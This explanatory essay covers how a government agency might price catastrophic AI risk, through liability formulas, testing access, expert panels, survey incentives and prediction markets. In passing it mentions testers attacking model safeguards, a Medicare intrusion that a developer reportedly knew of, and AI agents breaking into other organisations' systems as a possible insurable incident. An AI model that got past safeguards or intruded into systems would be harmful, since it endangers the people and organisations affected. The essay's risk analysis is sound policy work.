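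In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, the legal scholar Ben Gil Friedman (2025) proposes that when one frontier developer causes a catastrophe it cannot afford, the others should pay. Each would owe a share in proportion to its riskiness, which the authorities would approximate with a formula based on its training compute, its models' parameter counts (the number of adjustable values in each model) and its revenue from AI. A shorter version, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, mentions only compute and revenue. The scheme is based on the state funds through which American insurers cover the customers of a failed competitor.

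Friedman expects developers to watch each other once they share the bill. They might agree on outside audits, share safety tools, or form a mutual insurer that charges risky members more. The scheme could require a developer to exhaust its own money before its rivals pay, so that it doesn't rely on theirs. But Friedman doubts that bankrupting the developer is always wise, since its assets might go to a less careful owner. Alternatives Friedman suggests include setting a fixed damages threshold or treating the rivals' payments as loans.

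The formula itself gives developers only a weak incentive to reduce risk. Suppose that a developer's rivals have a combined 0.4% chance each year of a disaster that leaves $170 billion unpaid, and that the developer's share is 25%. Its expected bill is $170 million a year. It would save about $13 million by reducing its compute, parameters and revenue enough to lower its riskiness score by 10%. Halving the chance that a thief steals its model, or monitoring its users more closely, would save it nothing under the formula.

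Parameter count is also a weak measure because new designs may reach dangerous capabilities at smaller sizes, a point Friedman raises against conventional regulation. Friedman supports the formula by comparing it with bank deposit insurance, but an AI formula would have no past failures to check against, whereas the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can check its risk measures against about 500 bank failures between 2008 and 2014 alone.

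Still, a formula is cheap to administer, lets a developer predict its premium, and leaves little to lobby over once the law has fixed the weights. An agency could start with a formula and replace parts of it as its models improve.

### What the agency would need to see

The worked scenario shows what information an agency would need. Its testers must be able to attack the model themselves, including versions the public never sees, to estimate whether safeguards hold. The agency also needs incident reports and records of banned accounts to count attempts. For biological and nuclear risks, some of the best evidence is secret. Anthropic said in 2025 that the US National Nuclear Security Administration had been testing its models' nuclear knowledge in a classified setting. A government agency could obtain such results more easily than a private insurer. However, a developer would struggle to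 challenge a premium based on evidence it isn't allowed to see.

Trout doubts that an agency could learn enough about developers, and he also objects to the cost. He expects his survey of experts to be cheaper, and it would let developers reveal what their private information implies about the risk without disclosing it. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he adds that agencies lack the discipline of a profit motive and have fewer resources than private insurers.

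The objection about cost is easier to answer. According to Carpenter and colleagues, the Treasury's terrorism programme costs $4–7 million a year, which is small compared with a single $50 million premium. A real testing agency would cost much more, though, because insurers do most of the work in the terrorism programme and nobody has to inspect an AI model.

Trout's own example, nuclear insurance, suggests that inspection helps narrow the information gap. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers nuclear plants' liability, regularly sends specialist engineers to inspect the plants, and nuclear insurers use causal models to set prices. An agency with legal powers could demand at least as much access. The European Union's AI Act already allows the European Commission to require access to general-purpose models to evaluate them.

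The agency could also charge more when evidence is missing. If a developer would not let it test the safeguards, the agency could assume that attackers get past them 60% of the time instead of 30%. The blackout scenario would then cost $36 million instead of $18 million, and a developer with good safeguards would have a reason to prove it. This works for facts the developer knows, but it does much less about abilities the developer has not discovered, which a survey of experts would not reveal either.

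### Capture

An agency with this much access would depend on the companies whose risk it prices. Most people who can test a frontier model have worked for a developer or might want to. Developers would supply much of the data, and if fees funded the agency, a handful of companies would pay nearly all of its budget. Politicians could also press it to keep premiums low for an industry they consider strategic.

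American bank supervision offers unusually good evidence on how much this matters. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, on a schedule that the bank does not choose. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, used this rotation to compare how the two treated the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed. The paper attributed the leniency partly to state regulators' concern for the local economy and partly to a shortage of resources. It found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped to get jobs at the banks.

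That result suggests that banning examiners from moving to industry, the usual remedy for capture, might accomplish less than a national mandate and a secure budget. But the result comes from one industry, banking, with thousands of firms. With five AI developers, each examiner's next employer would be much easier to guess.

Deposit insurance also shows how political pressure can undermine risk-based premiums without changing the risk estimates. From 1996 to 2006, federal law largely prevented the FDIC from charging well-rated banks while its fund was above a target level, and more than 90% of banks paid nothing. The fund was in deficit by the end of 2009, and the FDIC had to collect three years of premiums in advance. Legislators could restrict an AI fund's premiums in the same way after a few quiet years, which are normal because catastrophes are rare.

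### Checks on the agency

Florida separates the people who build risk models from the people who approve them. After Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers in 1992, the state created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology. Private firms build the models, and an insurer can use one to justify its rates only if the commission has accepted it. The members include actuaries, a meteorologist, a statistician, a structural engineer, a computer scientist and the state's insurance consumer advocate. The commission publishes its standards in advance, and a team of specialists visits each modelling firm to examine its trade secrets. The state also paid for a public model at Florida International University, which regulators can compare with the private ones.

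Much of this would suit AI. Confidential visits would protect security-sensitive details, and one industry would find it harder to dominate a mixed panel than a single agency head. Comparing competing models would also show how much the risk estimate depends on who built the model. But the commission can test a hurricane model against more than a century of storms, whereas an AI commission could check only whether the modellers had reasoned carefully. Carefully built models might still give estimates that differ tenfold, so the AI commission would have to stop developers from choosing whichever accepted model gave them the lowest premium.

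Another safeguard is the professional independence of government actuaries. The chief actuary of Social Security, the American public pension system, signs a published opinion each year on whether the official forecasts use reasonable methods and assumptions. By law, the government can remove the chief actuary of Medicare, its health insurance scheme for older people, only for cause.

That protection proved incomplete in 2003, when Congress was debating a new drug benefit. Medicare's chief actuary, Richard Foster, expected it to cost well over $500 billion in ten years, while Congress was using an estimate of about $400 billion. The health department's inspector general later confirmed that Foster's superior, Thomas Scully, had threatened to punish him if he gave Congress his figures. The bill passed before the higher estimate became public. An AI actuary would need a legal duty to publish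 the unadjusted estimate, so that ministers who wanted a lower premium would have to overrule it openly. The drug benefit eventually cost far less than Foster had projected, so his independence had not made his forecast accurate.

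## Structured expert panels

An honest official can still forecast badly, as Richard Foster did, and a premium based on one person's judgement reflects that person's mistakes. An agency could instead consult a panel through structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for obtaining, testing and combining experts' probability judgements. Researchers use it where there is little past data, for example to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels.

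### The procedure

The agency first chooses a mix of specialists for the panel, because pricing an AI catastrophe takes knowledge of model safeguards, disease, power grids and insured losses. The panel might also include superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. They tend to know less about the subject than the specialists but more about probability.

Next come the questions, which must describe the covered loss precisely enough for an outsider to settle later whether it happened.

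Each expert then answers in private. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), each expert gave the facilitator a lowest plausible, highest plausible and best estimate for every price change. Asking for both ends of the range makes people think about how they might be wrong. The panel discusses the answers, mostly to find out where members read a question differently or know something the others don't. Everyone answers again, and the agency combines the results.

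The best-known protocols differ mainly in how they handle discussion. In a Delphi study, the experts don't have to meet. They send in answers and reasons, read an anonymous summary, and answer again for two or three rounds. Anonymity keeps an expert's reputation from swaying the others, but misunderstandings of the question can be slow to surface. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts answer privately and then meet with a facilitator. They try to agree on the probabilities that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to them. IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) also includes a discussion, but each expert then gives a second private answer, and a formula combines these second answers.

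IDEA looks like the best fit for setting a premium. A SHELF consensus depends on the facilitator and on whoever argues best, and nobody can recalculate it afterwards. With IDEA, the agency can publish the formula for combining the experts' answers in advance and keep every answer on file.

### Weighting experts by their record

The simplest formula weights every expert equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft, proposed weighting experts by their performance on test questions whose answers only the analysts know. He called this the classical model.

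For each test question, an expert states the values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These three values create four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, the ranges, from lowest to highest, should contain about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers, or about 1, 9, 9 and 1 out of 20.

The calibration score is based on how far the observed shares (s) are from the expected ones (p). The analyst adds up s × ln(s/p) over the four bins, which gives zero for a perfect match, and multiplies the sum by twice the number of questions. For a well-calibrated expert, the result roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance.

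The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes an interval slightly wider than needed to cover the true value and everybody's answers, then calculates the share of it (r) that each of the expert's bins occupies. The score is the sum of p × ln(p/r) over the bins, where p is the bin's probability, averaged over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. The analyst usually picks the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the highest score.

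Here are three imaginary experts, with invented information scores and a cutoff of 0.05:

| Expert | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 87% |
| Overconfident | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.5 | 0.015 | 0% |
| Vague | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.14 | 13% |

In early tests, this weighting beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases, according to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022). But the comparison favored Cooke's method, because the analysts judged the weights on the same questions they had used to set them and used Cooke's own score to do so.

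Cross-validation is fairer because it sets the weights on some of the questions and scores them on the rest. Abigail Colson and Cooke did this in 2017 for 33 studies, using 80% of the questions to set the weights, and performance weights beat equal weights in 26. They won because they were about twice as informative, but their calibration score was only about three-quarters that of equal weights. When setting a premium, a range that misses the truth is worse than one that is too wide, so the result supports performance weights less strongly than 26 out of 33 suggests. Robert Clemen's earlier cross-validation had found no clear advantage for them. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) also reports Bolger and Rowe's objection that the weights themselves are uncertain.

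The calibration score also treats the test questions as independent, which would be a particular problem for AI. If all 20 questions concern next year's AI benchmarks, an expert who misjudges the pace of progress will miss many of them for that one reason. If the 20 questions carry as much information as ten independent ones, the overconfident expert's calibration score rises from 0.006 to 0.10, and his weight rises from zero to about 16%. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence.

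An agency could use the test questions to screen experts, dropping the badly calibrated ones and weighting the rest equally. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) gives this some support. In its experiment with panels of language models, simple averaging was competitive when every member was strong but became fragile when unreliable members joined.

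### Combining the answers

Suppose four experts pass the test and put the annual chance of a covered loss in the illustrative case at 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 3%. The agency still has to choose which kind of average to use. The table shows the pure premium for each choice and how it changes if one expert revises an estimate.

| Rule | Combined probability | Pure premium | If the 3% becomes 10% | If the 0.1% becomes 0.0001% |
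|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.1% | $110 million | $285 million | $108 million |
| Median | 0.65% | $65 million | $65 million | $65 million |
| Geometric mean | 0.55% | $55 million | $74 million | $10 million |

The arithmetic mean is arguably the best estimate of the expected loss. If one of the four experts is right and the agency cannot tell which, the fair price is the average of $10 million, $30 million, $100 million and $300 million, which is $110 million. An insurer that charged less would lose money on average. The drawback is that the mean depends heavily on the highest answer, which contributes $75 million of the $110 million.

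The geometric mean treats the gap between 0.1% and 1% as equal to the gap between 1% and 10%. This makes sense if the experts share the same evidence and differ because of errors that multiply, as they do in a long event tree. But a single answer near zero can greatly lower the mean, and an answer of exactly zero makes both the mean and the premium based on it zero.

The median resists both kinds of outlier, but it does not reflect how alarmed the most alarmed expert is. Protection against one dishonest answer matters a lot for a compulsory premium because so much money is at stake. The agency can charge for the experts' disagreement through a separate load.

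### What panels have said about AI

The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. Participants could win prize money for persuading others. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster a 9% chance. The median forecasts for human extinction were 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

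The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.1%. Spread evenly over the 78 years, these come to about 0.16% and 0.03% a year. Four months of discussion hardly changed either group's estimates. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants may have looked for evidence to confirm their views because they didn't expect to be proved wrong about 2100 any time soon. The long wait would matter less for an annual premium, but an agency should not count on discussion to produce agreement.

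Biological risk is closer to being insurable. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the institute asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Only the extra 1.2 percentage points would be attributable to AI. If five equally risky developers shared that increase, every such epidemic cost over $11 billion, and investigators could trace each one to its source, each developer's pure premium would be $24 million.

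The institute also runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In May and June 2026 it asked members about an AI-caused catastrophe of the same size as in the tournament, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

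| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An agency would have to decide how likely each scenario is, and that choice alone could change the estimate for the years to 2030 by a factor of about twelve.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), reports much higher figures. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years, assuming no new precautions. The panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of these risks, including 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. But a catastrophe here could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or an intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies, and did not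 estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe occurs.

### Whether skill carries over to catastrophes

An agency could test forecasters on questions that resolve within a year or two and then trust the most accurate ones about catastrophes, but in the tournament this would not have settled the disagreement about long-term risk. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. The median of everyone's answers was more accurate than the typical individual by about one standard deviation.

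The experts predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did. Both groups underestimated it, but the experts had given the actual outcomes on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

A laboratory trial produced the opposite ranking, with the median superforecaster closer to the result than the median virologist. Active Site, a non-profit, tested whether language models available in mid-2025 helped 153 novices carry out three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of the novices with the models, 5.2% completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could explain. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters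 and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had collected predictions beforehand. For the group with the models, the median superforecaster predicted 16% and the median virologist 40%. The samples of forecasters were small, and the differences between the forecasting groups were not statistically significant.

The evidence is limited to four benchmarks and one trial, but it may mean that AI experts are better at predicting what models can do, and superforecasters at predicting what people will manage to do with them. A catastrophe usually depends on both, which is a reason to include both groups on the panel.

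The trial also showed how an observable result can shift a premium. Before seeing the result, the middle half of the forecasters put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 anywhere from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Among the 65 who answered again afterward, the range narrowed and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which would cut a pure premium by a third.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should give such numbers little weight. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that forecasts of AI-caused extinction are not based on any validated model or method, and that a state must be able to justify costly policies to people who reasonably disagree. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP. Their objection is strongest for extinction. AI has never caused an $11 billion loss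 either, but smaller losses along the way would give the panel some feedback.

Several forecasters are trying to use that feedback. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project called AIRO, in which AI systems forecast disasters of increasing size, from those that cost a billion pounds or kill a thousand people to those that kill a tenth of humanity. An agency could ask its panel about AI losses above $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion as well as $11 billion. If the smaller losses occurred three times as often as predicted, the agency would have reason to doubt the panel's forecast for the largest losses too, though those might have different causes.

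Testing low probabilities directly takes many questions. A forecaster who says 1% on 300 unrelated questions should expect about three of the events to happen. If none happens, 1% was probably too high, because a correct forecast would give that result only 5% of the time. To distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%, the agency would need about 3,000 questions. AI forecasters could answer that many cheaply, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, however, they did worse on conditional questions, and it is unclear whether they have caught up.

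### Trout's AI Disaster Insurance Program

Under Trout's proposal, a government agency would survey a panel of experts regularly, perhaps once a year, and use their answers to set the scale of fees per training run until the next survey. A developer could train a new frontier model only if it had taken part in the latest survey.

Most respondents would be independent experts. Insurers and government bodies would join if they had no conflict of interest. Developers would also answer, but the agency could ignore a developer's answer when calculating that developer's fee.

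Trout would also pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a mechanism that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents collectively predicted. In theory, respondents then earn the most, on average, by answering honestly, provided that most others do too and nobody has an outside reason to lie.

If the agency ignores a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee, it still counts the answers from the developer's rivals. Suppose 20 people answer, five of them from developers, and the agency uses the arithmetic mean. If 18 of the 19 answers that count towards one developer's fee average 0.5% and the other, from a rival, is 10%, the mean rises from 0.5% to 1% and the pure premium from $50 million to $100 million.

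Trout accepts that developers could lower everyone's fees by coordinating, but expects each to gain by breaking the agreement and raising its competitors' costs. That incentive protects the fund against low estimates, but it doesn't protect a developer whose rivals all exaggerate its risk. Coordination may also be more stable than he expects, because five companies that answer the same survey every year have time to reward cooperation and punish betrayal.

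He would therefore fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. If the five developers agreed to report zero for one another while the other 15 respondents averaged 0.5%, each developer would save about $10 million a year. With a one in five chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $50 million per developer for each year of the agreement to deter them.

Participants would have to be barred from surveying other experts shortly before the official survey, because the payment scheme works only if people predict the other answers from their own knowledge of the subject. That requirement also makes the scheme hard to combine with IDEA or Delphi, in which experts see one another's answers before they finish. The agency could pay only for the first, private answers, but it would then have to decide whether to base the premium on those or on the revised ones.

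### Who chooses the panel and the questions

A panel can produce a biased price even if all its members are honest. Another project by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

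If a panel of ten were drawn from these groups and each member gave their group's figure, the median would be 20% with six concerned members and 0.12% with four. Replacing two people would cut the median by a factor of more than 160, while the arithmetic mean would fall only from about 12% to 8%. The median protects against one extreme member but can depend heavily on who picks the panel. With a larger panel, the agency could drop the top and bottom tenth of the answers and average the rest, which would limit the influence of both extreme members and whoever picks the panel.

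The persuasion tournament shows how a panel can unintentionally favor one view. In comments on the institute's announcement, one reader quotes its report as saying that about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. Another reader notes that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Perhaps people who already worry about such risks are more willing to spend months forecasting them.

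Funding needs the same scrutiny. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, and two of its staff sat on the panel, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Saeri and colleagues say that the bank did not influence the data or the analysis, and two people among 272 could hardly move an average. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, supported a survey of national security experts. In that survey, 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 10 million people, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*. Neither tie shows that the results are wrong, but a developer facing a $50 million bill would certainly raise both ties. An agency could avoid the argument by paying for the panel out of general taxation.

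The pool of specialists is also small. Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, and Malcolm Murray, who led the cyberattack modelling, both co-wrote the Delphi study, and many of its co-authors were also panellists. An agency that used Murray's models and then consulted a panel that included him would count some of the same judgements twice. An agency could publish a list of qualified people with their financial interests, bar anyone who had recently taken money from a developer, and draw the panel at random each year. Random selection would make it harder for a developer to hire likely panellists as consultants in advance.

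The wording of the questions influences the results at least as much as the choice of panel. The median expert on LEAP gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a major harm event by 2050, but the question counted any event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The losses from 50 deaths would fall far short of an $11 billion retention and layer. In the Delphi study, the "severe" level for financial loss ended at $10 billion and the "catastrophic" level began above $100 billion, so most losses just large enough to exhaust the illustrative layer fell between the two.

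The format of the question also matters. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the odds of extinction ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage, the estimates were about a million times lower, according to a reader commenting on the announcement. One of the institute's staff replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought it would be smaller for experts and superforecasters, though nobody in the discussion could say how much smaller. An agency could use each format with half its panel and investigate any difference in the answers.

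Answers to a sound question can still be misreported. LEAP once asked members to predict what share of the panel would choose each of several descriptions of AI in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as probabilities of those outcomes. It corrected the report after critics pointed out the error, according to the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. If an agency made the same mistake when setting premiums, developers would already have paid them by the time it was corrected.

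### Whether developers' staff should take part

Excluding developers' employees from a panel would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. Many hold shares in their employer, and all of them know that a high risk estimate costs it money.

Their bias can also push estimates up. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Harford. That is far above either tournament group's estimate. Staff who join a company because they fear the technology may overstate the risk, while others may have stopped noticing it.

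The case for including AI companies' current employees is that they learn of problems first. OpenAI reportedly knew of the Medicare intrusion for at least ten days before it told the Australian government. A panel of outsiders that met in that time would not have known about it, however well calibrated its members were. Former employees could supply some inside knowledge, but what they know goes out of date within months, and some still own shares.

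Developers' staff can supply that knowledge without voting. The agency could require each developer to send engineers to the discussion, let the panel question them in confidence, and penalise false or incomplete answers. The independent members would then make their final estimates without the engineers. Because the panellists would hear secrets that Trout's survey would let developers keep, they would need security clearance and would have to be barred from working for competitors. The panel might still fail to ask about something important, so the agency could also collect the engineers' own estimates separately. If these were well above the panel's, the company could be required to explain the difference before the agency set its premium.

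## Prediction markets as a source of probabilities

In a prediction market, an engineer who thinks the accepted risk estimate is too low can act on that belief without a seat on any panel. A contract might pay $1 if a developer has a covered event and nothing otherwise. If it trades at half a cent, the agency can read the price as a 0.5% probability, the figure in the illustrative case. Anyone who thinks the probability is 1% expects to double her money by buying, and her purchases push the price up.

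The price need not equal the traders' average belief, because some traders stake more than others. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a result that the economist Charles Manski derived for traders who stake everything on the side they prefer. At a price of p, their average belief could lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p². At half a cent, that range runs from 0.0025% to almost 1%. Under other assumptions about how much traders stake, the price equals their average belief.

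Exchange rules can also distort the figure. In the data that Bürgi and colleagues studied, which end in April 2025, the federally regulated American exchange Kalshi traded only in whole cents from 1 to 99. Even at the lowest price of 1 cent, a contract on the covered event would have implied a pure premium of $100 million.

### Keeping a thin market open

Few people would trade contracts on one developer's catastrophes, so a buyer might find no seller. The agency could solve this with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of any trade. The most common design is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson invented. For a yes/no question, the program counts the "yes" contracts (y) and "no" contracts (n) that it has sold and calculates a cost function:

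C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A trader pays the amount by which her purchase raises C. The price of a "yes" contract at any moment is:

price = e^(y/b) ÷ (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The agency chooses b, which determines how much money it takes to move the price and limits how much the agency can lose. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives the maximum loss as b × ln N if all N outcomes start at the same price. In a catastrophe market they wouldn't, because the catastrophe would open much lower than 50 cents. For any opening price, *LOPMM* (2026) gives the loss as b × ln(closing price ÷ opening price) for the outcome that occurs, which can't exceed b × ln(1 ÷ opening price). With b at $1 million and an opening price of half a cent, the agency could lose up to $5.3 million if the event happened and up to about $5,000 if it didn't.

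Such a market pays very little for information. A trader who believes the probability is 1% would buy about 698,000 "yes" contracts for roughly $5,040, raising the price to 1 cent. If she is right, she can expect a profit of about $1,940, although her trade has added $50 million to the pure premium. To offer her an expected $100,000, enough to fund some serious research, the agency would have to raise b to about $51 million and be ready to lose $270 million. It would rarely lose that much. At a true probability of 0.5%, even traders who knew the outcome in advance would cost it only about $1.6 million a year on average.

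### Pricing one developer

The agency could list a separate contract for each developer, with the same trigger as the insurance policy. Single-name markets like these seem to attract informed traders. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that informed trading moved prices more in single-name markets than in broad ones. But a contract on a catastrophe would almost always expire worthless, so traders would learn little about their own accuracy.

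Lesser incidents happen often enough to give traders feedback. A contract could pay if a developer's models cause losses above $100 million in a year, or if its agents break into another organisation's systems. The agency would then treat the contract's price like a near-miss frequency, multiplying it by the chance that such an incident escalates into a catastrophe, and add the chance of a catastrophe with no lesser incident before it.

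The market supplies only the first of these numbers. Suppose it puts the chance of a loss above $100 million at 20%. If each tenfold increase in size makes losses a third as common, the pure premium for the $10 billion layer is more than $200 million. If it makes them a tenth as common, the premium is about $20 million, and if a thirtieth as common, about $2 million. Past AI losses can't settle which ratio is right, so the agency would still need a panel or an event tree to estimate it, which is the hardest judgement involved.

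The link would also change once developers' premiums depended on it. A developer could halve its risk of a $100 million loss by blocking ordinary fraud, which would halve its premium, while the danger of an engineered pathogen stayed the same. The agency would therefore have to re-estimate the link for each developer, probably every year. It could use a conditional contract, which refunds traders unless the lesser incident happens. But at odds of 1 in 40 that contract would trade at 2.5 cents, and prices that low are hard to trust.

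### Markets against polls and forecasters

Elections provide the best evidence for prediction markets. Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares markets with poll-based models in the 2024 American elections. In the national presidential race, every market-based forecast was more accurate than every model. Kalshi also beat the models in the state and Senate races, with Brier scores from 0.094 to 0.281 in individual states. But a trader who used the FiveThirtyEight model to bet against Kalshi's prices on control of the House of Representatives would have earned 32 cents per dollar. Kalshi's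 markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days and had little money in them, were less accurate. A market on one developer's catastrophes would probably resemble these district markets more than the presidential ones.

One election is also a small sample, since a forecaster who leans towards the eventual winner scores well every day. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports a less flattering measure for the same election cycle, the share of markets that predicted the outcome better than chance. That share was only 67% on Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based exchange with $2.4 billion in volume. It was highest on PredictIt, which had far less volume and tightly limited each trader's position.

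Markets have a less clear advantage over pools of forecasters. In a 2017 study by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, more than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events, some by trading and others by stating probabilities. Market prices beat the simple average of the stated probabilities. But teams of forecasters beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent answers and to people with good records, and corrected the average for underconfidence. The teams' advantage was largest early in long-running questions, which is when an agency would have to set an annual premium.

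These scores provide little evidence about how accurate forecasts of catastrophes are. If an event has a true probability of 0.5%, a forecaster who says 5% has an expected Brier score only 0.002 worse than one who says 0.5%, but a pure premium based on the 5% forecast would be ten times too high.

### Prices below five cents

Gamblers tend to overpay for unlikely outcomes, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. Bürgi and colleagues found it in 313,972 prices on Kalshi, where buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average. The bias appeared at every level of trading volume, though it may have weakened in 2025. Jonathan Becker, in *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, found a smaller gap in 72.1 million Kalshi trades, with contracts at 5 cents winning 4.18% of the time. Buyers of "yes" at 1 cent could expect to lose 41%,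 which implies that the events happened about 0.6% of the time. An agency that treated the 1-cent price as a 1% probability would charge $100 million to cover a $10 billion loss, when the fair premium was about $59 million.

Polymarket's record depends on how one averages it. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. They calculated what buyers of cheap contracts would have earned by holding them to the end:

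| What gets equal weight | Below 10 cents | Below 5 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | −17.9% |
| Each contract | −6.3% | −0.5% |
| Each event, with related contracts grouped | +4.1% | +8.0% |

So there is no single correction an agency could apply to a Polymarket price below 5 cents. For contracts below 10 cents, the average error in the probability is about a quarter of a percentage point, and its direction depends on the weighting. An error of that size would matter little in most markets, but in the illustrative case it would move the pure premium by about $24 million, or nearly half.

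The bias is worse when the outcome is further away. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) analysed 353 million trades on both exchanges and found that prices more than a month before the outcome were too close to 50%. The average Kalshi correction for those prices would lower 5% to about 2%, and the correction for political contracts would lower it to 0.6%. Le left out prices below 5 cents, so extending either correction to half a cent would be guesswork. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) found that Kalshi traders overpriced combined bets on several separate games, and did so more as the number of games rose. Traders might similarly overprice a catastrophe that requires several safeguards to fail.

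### Problems specific to catastrophe

A trader who thinks a 1-cent contract is overpriced must put up 99 cents to win 1 cent. If the contract runs for a year and government bonds pay 4%, she would earn more from bonds, even if she were certain that the event would not happen. With that certainty, betting against the event beats bonds only if the contract trades above 3.8 cents. A contract on an event with a true probability of 0.5% could therefore trade anywhere from about 0.5 to 4.3 cents without giving an informed trader a reason to correct the price. A ten-year contract on an impossible event could trade at 32 cents. An exchange can largely fix this by paying interest on traders' stakes.

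Paying interest does not solve the problem with contracts on extinction, which is that a buyer who turns out to be right cannot collect. The contract is worth nothing to her at any probability, so its price would stay near zero even if every trader expected to die. A smaller disaster that destroyed the exchange or the banks would cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

Two people can get around this by paying in the opposite order. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction by AI. Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity was still around in 2030, a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation. The interest rate in a market for such loans would reflect impatience and default risk as well as fear of extinction, and an agency could not easily separate the three.

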